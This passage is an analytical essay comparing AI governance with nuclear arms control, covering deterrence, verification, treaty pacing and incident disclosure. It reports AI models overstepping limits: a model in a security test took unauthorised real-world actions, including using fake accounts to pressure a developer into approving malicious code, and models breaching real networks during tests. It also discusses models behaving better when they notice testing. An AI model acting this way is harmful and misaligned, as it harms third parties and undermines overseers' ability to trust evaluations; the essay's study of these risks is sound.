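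Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the nuclear model may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to acquire, Vermeer uses the rules for genetic engineering as the model. AI is becoming more efficient so quickly that a capability that belongs in the first group when it appears may belong in the second a few years later.

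### A weapon without aims

A nuclear weapon has no aims, so deterrence only has to work on the people who control it. Threats could work the same way on a government racing to build superintelligence, but they might not work on an AI with goals its developers did not intend. Waltz argued that even reckless rulers don't want to lose everything, but nobody knows what a future AI would count as a loss. It might also have copies running elsewhere, so a threat to shut one down might not deter it.

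Current models provide some early evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

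Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where the safeguards are on. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These faults amount to recklessness in carrying out instructions, which falls short of a plan to escape human control. Even so, they mark a difference from nuclear weapons, since no warhead has ever looked for a way around its lock.

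Testing is harder for the same reason, because an AI model, unlike a warhead, may behave better when it notices a test. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why. The models may have had better training, or they may have noticed they were being tested. If they noticed, passing the test shows much less about how they will behave elsewhere.

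Arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that both sides can check. Under the INF Treaty, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to show that AI lacks comparable measurements. Researchers can partly read what goes on inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

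### Slow treaties and fast models

Negotiators could spend years on a nuclear treaty because the weapons changed little in that time. New START's definitions still fit American and Russian forces when the treaty expired, fifteen years after taking effect.

AI developers don't leave negotiators that much time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the length of task the best models can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, doubles about every five months. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in the five years between NPT review conferences, or 64-fold if progress were half as fast. The pace has also changed without warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024.

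It is not even clear what a treaty should measure. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

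Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures but warns that pretraining loss leaves out later training. In his example, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results and can create alignment problems. SALT I had a similar flaw because it limited launchers but not warheads.

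Horowitz and Kahn see a deeper difference in that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, so there is an obvious line to defend, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that the nuclear line was never obvious either, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. That is a fair correction, and governments could negotiate a limit for AI as they did for Iran's uranium enrichment, which was capped at 3.67 percent. But while uranium at 3.67 percent is no closer to a bomb than it was in 2015, they would have to keep revising an AI limit because the same 10^25 training operations produce a more capable model every year.

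### Companies and states

States own every nuclear arsenal, but private companies lead AI development. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, worry that these companies may give too little weight to national interests. A treaty between governments would bind the companies only through each country's own laws.

The fact that companies develop AI can be an advantage, because governments routinely regulate companies, while no regulator could have inspected Stalin's laboratories. Research on domestic regulation is the most optimistic part of the literature that Hatz reviews. It focuses mainly on industries such as nuclear power, where operators have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. A government could impose the same requirement on AI developers without an agreement with a rival country.

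Once a developer publishes a model, regulators have much less control over it, because no later law or treaty can reliably recall the copies people have downloaded. Secret models may not stay secret. In a 2022 study that Hatz describes, Ord noted that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concluded that developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain.

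### Why the NPT did better than the Baruch Plan

In a 2025 RAND study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues ask why the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worked and the Baruch Plan did not. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the time of the NPT, each superpower could devastate the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments can reach a broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in joint restraint.

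The NPT also required much less of the superpowers, since both could keep their weapons. And it succeeded slowly. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China declined to join, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, and the last four built bombs.

If rivals have to feel vulnerable before they accept limits on AI, they may agree only when one of them is close to superintelligence, which could be too late. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states looks easier, because the United States and China could both gain from that without slowing their own AI development.

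Sharing safety technology might need less agreement. Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides. Helping a rival install a weapon lock, for example, can reveal how the weapons work. Ding applies these lessons to proposals for similar locks on AI.

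AI developers already face this problem. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If a friendly assessor can't publish such evidence, American and Chinese developers will struggle to share it with each other.

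### Harm that people can see

Hiroshima gave governments a shared picture of the danger, and several of the works in Hatz's review stress that AI has nothing comparable. The incidents of 2026 were so easy to miss that Anthropic had to search its own records to find them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. A fourth case, from January, was in records that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

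These incidents resemble nuclear close calls more than Hiroshima, and the public learned about them much sooner. The January case came to light after about seven months, compared with more than thirty years for the submarine B-59. Anthropic announced changes to its practices within about a month of the first disclosure. The quick disclosure and response are encouraging, but they depended on a company choosing to look and to publish. Scares led to many of the measures that made nuclear weapons safer, and incidents as quiet as these may not frighten governments enough to adopt similar measures for AI.

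### Whether AI is easier or harder to manage

One argument that AI is easier to manage than nuclear weapons is that its developers have a commercial reason to make it safer. Armed forces resisted locks that might stop a weapon from firing, while an AI company's customers don't want a product that breaks into other people's computers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons.

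AI can also help people defend against the dangers it creates. Anthropic's search was possible because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Researchers can also run the same model many times, as the British institute did, which is impossible with an event like the Cuban missile crisis. Finally, nobody has a superintelligence yet, so governments could agree not to build one before anyone had an arsenal to give up. Bohr wanted that kind of early agreement on nuclear weapons in 1944.

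Each of these advantages has limits. Customers notice frequent failures, but a company can sell a reliable product for years while the risk of a rare catastrophe grows. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. An AI reviewer may share the faults of the AI it reviews. Nobody has superintelligence, but the leading country would still have to give up its lead, and the chips already exist.

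The main argument that AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons is that AI, unlike a bomb, may speed up its own development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If AI research accelerated, compute limits would go out of date sooner, negotiators would have less time, and developers would understand each new model less well before starting on the next. METR's assessment found that much of the evidence about such acceleration at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

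The optimistic case is fairly strong for the AI of 2026, because people can test these systems, correct them and survive their mistakes. It is much weaker for superintelligence. A system that can tell when it is being tested and can act on its own could take away most of those advantages, and deterrence might not replace them.

### Findings that would shift the balance

The comparison with uranium would look stronger if new algorithms helped small projects very little. Developers could test this by training models with the methods of 2024 and 2026 at several scales, from 10^22 to 10^25 operations. If the newer methods saved as large a share of compute at the smallest scale as at the largest, limits on chips would lose their effect within a few years. Davidson has asked companies to publish data on how their algorithmic gains depend on scale.

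Auditors could test Dean and Larsen's scheme by having a willing company hide a forbidden training run among its ordinary work. Finding such runs repeatedly would resolve much of the doubt about verification. If the auditors missed runs large enough to matter, governments would have to rely on a much larger margin of safety or on spies and whistleblowers.

It would also help to know whether newer models behave well because of their training. Testers could compare a model's conduct in obvious tests with its conduct in ordinary use, or in tests it can't recognise. Similar results would make AI look more like a machine that engineers can certify. A large gap would mean a model's good record in tests deserves little trust.

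Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If the evaluators find that AI speeds up research only modestly, treaties and regulators have a better chance of keeping up. A severalfold speedup would leave even a well-designed agreement out of date before most governments had ratified it.
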